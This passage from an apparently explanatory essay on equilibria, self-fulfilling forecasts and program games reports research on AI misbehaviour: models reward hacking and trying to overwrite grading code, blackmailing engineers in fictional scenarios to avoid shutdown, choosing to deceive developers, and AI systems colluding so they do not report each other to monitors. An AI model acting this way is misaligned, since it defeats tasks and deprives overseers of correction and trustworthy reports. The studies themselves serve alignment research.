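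Weis and colleagues could not prove that a predictive equilibrium always exists. The 1954 theorem applies only if the response has no jumps, and fitting a neural network can cause them. Two very different settings of the network may fit the same games almost equally well, so a tiny change in the games can switch the best fit from one setting to the other. That switch changes how the agent plays and may skip over any point where play and prediction agree.

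They proved instead that two weaker kinds of equilibrium exist. A local equilibrium is a point where training by small steps would stop, though a distant parameter setting might fit much better. One exists if the parameters have a bounded range and the direction of each step changes continuously with them. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent averages the predictions of several parameter settings. The weights in the average can shift gradually as the games change, so there is no jump. A very large network can nearly reproduce such an average with a single setting. Neither proof shows whether training will reach an equilibrium or how many equilibria exist.

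In the experiments, each game lasted 100 rounds. Half of each agent's opponents were other learning agents, and half were simple players with fixed, randomly chosen odds of cooperating after each possible outcome. The researchers did not tell the agents which kind they were facing. The learning agents ended up cooperating with one another. But when the researchers revealed the opponent's identity at the start, or removed the simple players, the agents ended up defecting.

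Weis and colleagues explain this in steps that they tested separately:

1. An agent that meets many kinds of opponent learns to work out which kind it is facing and adapt within the game.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion. A new agent trained against it learned to reward its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating, while taking a larger share of the rewards.
3. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating.

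The result held across ten runs with different random starting points. The networks were small, and the game is the most studied in the field. Agents in the mixed population also learned to cooperate with a more standard learning method, but in some runs two extorting agents trained only against each other returned to defecting.

The agents are a practical version of an idea from Alexander Meulemans and colleagues' *Embedded universal predictive intelligence* (2025), in which an agent treats its own actions as part of the world it predicts. In a Nash equilibrium, a player takes the rival's strategy as given, while an embedded agent can also allow for the possibility that a similar agent will do whatever it does. If the embedded agent thinks its rival will match its move with probability *m*, cooperating in a single round is worth 2*m* − 1 and defecting is worth 2 − 2*m*, so it cooperates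 when *m* is above 0.75.

Meulemans and colleagues describe a subjective embedded equilibrium. It resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, like that of the baker who never tested her fear of a price war, except that each agent's model also predicts the agent's own actions. Weis and colleagues prove that a predictive equilibrium with perfectly fitting models is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium.

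### Forecasts about AI in the training data

Language models learn partly from what people have written about AI, including predictions that it will deceive people or resist being shut down. These predictions could help cause the behavior they describe. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post, argues that publishing a description of how AI might go wrong may make that outcome more likely.

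The post responded to an experiment at Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about a fictional version of the company's model, Claude. Claude often reward hacks in one set and never does in the other. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The documents discuss this behaviour without demonstrating it.

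In the largest model, training on documents that described a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on documents that described an honest one lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a smaller model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first kind of document and fell to 2.9% with the second. One model in the series showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why. Realistic further training removed almost all of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the code that grades an answer, but some milder effects remained. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they used far more text on one subject than a model's training data would normally contain.

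Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They added documents that described AI systems in particular scenarios and made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to protect its own goals. One group of questions used scenarios like those in the added documents, and the other tested whether the documents' effect spread to situations they did not cover.

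| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the internet | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that spread to other scenarios, and they worked much better than removing text about AI. The effect of documents about misaligned AI was small and did not spread. Models trained on ordinary internet text scored not far from the 50% expected from random guessing.

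The difference persisted after standard training to make the models helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because training more easily corrects a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world.

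The added documents resemble extreme forecasts, since in one set the AI always misbehaves and in the other it never does. If the rate of misbehaviour rose in a straight line between the two results, the response function would be 0.09 + 0.42*p*, where *p* is the forecast rate, with a single fixed point at about 0.16. A forecast above that point would increase misbehaviour, but the actual rate would be lower than the forecast. Nobody has measured the values in between, and the curve would also depend on how much of the training text contained the forecast.

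It is harder to show that such text explains the behaviour of a deployed model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's earlier finding that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quoted Anthropic's researchers as believing that the source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Silicon Canals had reported this explanation as proven, but corrected its article on 3 October 2026 to call it the researchers' preferred hypothesis. Silicon Canals also noted that later models may have read descriptions of the test itself, so a low rate of blackmail might not carry over to other situations.

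Attempts to reverse the effect provide stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a companion post, reports that training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about admirable AI systems cut this kind of misbehaviour more than threefold, even though the training material did not resemble the tests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result from 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on training tasks began to misbehave in other ways. Training on documents that broke the association between cheating and being a bad AI removed the wider misbehaviour.

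### Rivals who can read each other's code

Suppose two players each submit a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz asked which pairs of such programs would be stable. A pair is a program equilibrium if neither player can do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use the name CliqueBot for a prisoner's dilemma program that cooperates if its rival's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 1. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects, so the switcher earns 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two copies are in equilibrium. They only need to compare their code,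 so they don't have to simulate each other, which could go on forever.

CliqueBot also fails if one player renames a variable, because both programs then defect even though the change doesn't affect their logic. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues avoided this with a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its rival will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. They showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is large enough, even though each must prove that the other will cooperate before cooperating itself.

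Tennenholtz's folk theorem extends the idea to other payoffs. Programs can reach any payoffs that the players could produce by each choosing the odds of their actions, as long as each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself against a rival trying to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that amount is 0.

Suppose both players submit the same program. If the codes match, it has player A defect 40% of the time and player B always cooperate. Otherwise it defects. A earns 1.4 on average and B earns 0.2. B can't gain by switching, because any other program would earn her at most 0. The same construction works for any rate of defection by A up to 50%, where A earns 1.5 and B earns nothing. It is also still an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect.

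Players who can read the code know exactly what a submitted program will do, but many more outcomes could then be stable. Each player still has to predict which program the other will write, and in this example A and B would prefer different ones.

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other, such as which family of models the other belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated evolution where successful programs become more common. Weis and colleagues found the opposite when they told their agents who the opponent was. Their agents could not make commitments that depended on the other's code, so knowing the opponent only removed the need to adapt during the game.

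Cooperation between AI systems isn't always good for people. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to report another's misbehaviour, and if the two cooperate, they might not report each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that developers control how much such systems can learn about each other.

Language models can now read and write these programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a rival that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was meaningless. Strategies with random choices were harder to judge.

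Accuracy of this kind could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if it judges the rival to be a conditional cooperator like itself, and each judgement is independently right with probability *r*. With the payoffs above, such a program earns *r* on average against another one. A program that always defects earns 2(1 − *r*) against it, because the defector is sometimes mistaken for a conditional cooperator. Conditional cooperation therefore earns more when *r* is above 2/3. When *r* is 0.88, it earns 0.88 and the defector earns 0.24. Code written to mislead the program judging it would lower *r*, and the benchmark's strategies came from a public library that was not designed to mislead.

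Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games, rewriting them after seeing the rival's previous code. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried more often to exploit their rivals, but did not substantially outscore them. In simulated evolution among the three types in the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on the non-deceptive type or the deceptive one, depending on its starting mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. The prisoner's dilemma was probably in the models' training data, so the coin game is a better guide to new situations.

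### Would capable agents settle on one number?

An AI agent that has to act needs a way to choose when several equilibria are possible. Some of the methods already described, including FixDT, Harsanyi and Selten's theory and a shared reflective oracle, would give it a single credence. If an agent on the bank-run curve always adopts the lowest fixed point and knows that it does, its credence in a run should be 0.146. An agent that can read its own code has evidence that it follows this rule, and if all the depositors are copies of one program, each also has evidence that the others follow it.

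Another argument for sharp credences, made by the philosopher Adam Elga in 2010, is that someone with an imprecise credence can turn down a sure profit. Suppose an agent's credence in a run ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, and it buys a bet only if it expects no loss at any credence in that range. It refuses to pay 30 cents for a bet that pays $1 if there is a run, then refuses to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if there isn't. Buying both would have cost 80 cents and paid $1 whether or not there was a run. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that a sensible agent would remember the earlier offer and consider the two bets together.

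Critics accept that a capable agent will act as if it had one number, but deny that the number has to reflect evidence. An agent built to adopt the highest fixed point would have a credence of 0.854. Like the depositor and the investor under FixDT, it and the other agent would know the same curve and disagree only because of how they choose. A forced bet shows which price an agent will accept, but not that evidence supports that price, because an agent with no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.5 must still accept one.

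The agents that Weis and colleagues trained assign a probability to everything, including what would follow an action that nobody ever takes. At equilibrium, the games contain no information about such an action, so many different predictions fit equally well. To prove that their equilibrium matches that of Meulemans and colleagues, Weis and colleagues assume that any untried action would lead to the lowest possible reward. A trained network's prediction instead depends on its starting parameters and earlier training, and it is sharp even though nothing that happened supports it over the alternatives.

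A language model may also have more than one exact probability for a sentence, because it assigns a probability to each possible next word and can state a probability when asked. The study of grammatical judgements found that what a model reports can differ from the probabilities it uses. For the sentence π, which is true only if its own probability is at most 1/2, any exact credence that the agent can read in itself will be wrong.

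The defenders of sharp credences are probably right about how capable agents will behave, because a program that has to bet will produce a price, but other people can't take that number at face value, as the critics say. Suppose one AI system tells a bank regulator that the chance of a run is 0.146 and another tells her 0.854. If she averages these as though they were two measurements, she gets 0.5, the fixed point that beliefs move away from. She would learn more by looking at the curve that relates belief to the chance of a run and asking which rule each system used to choose a point on it.
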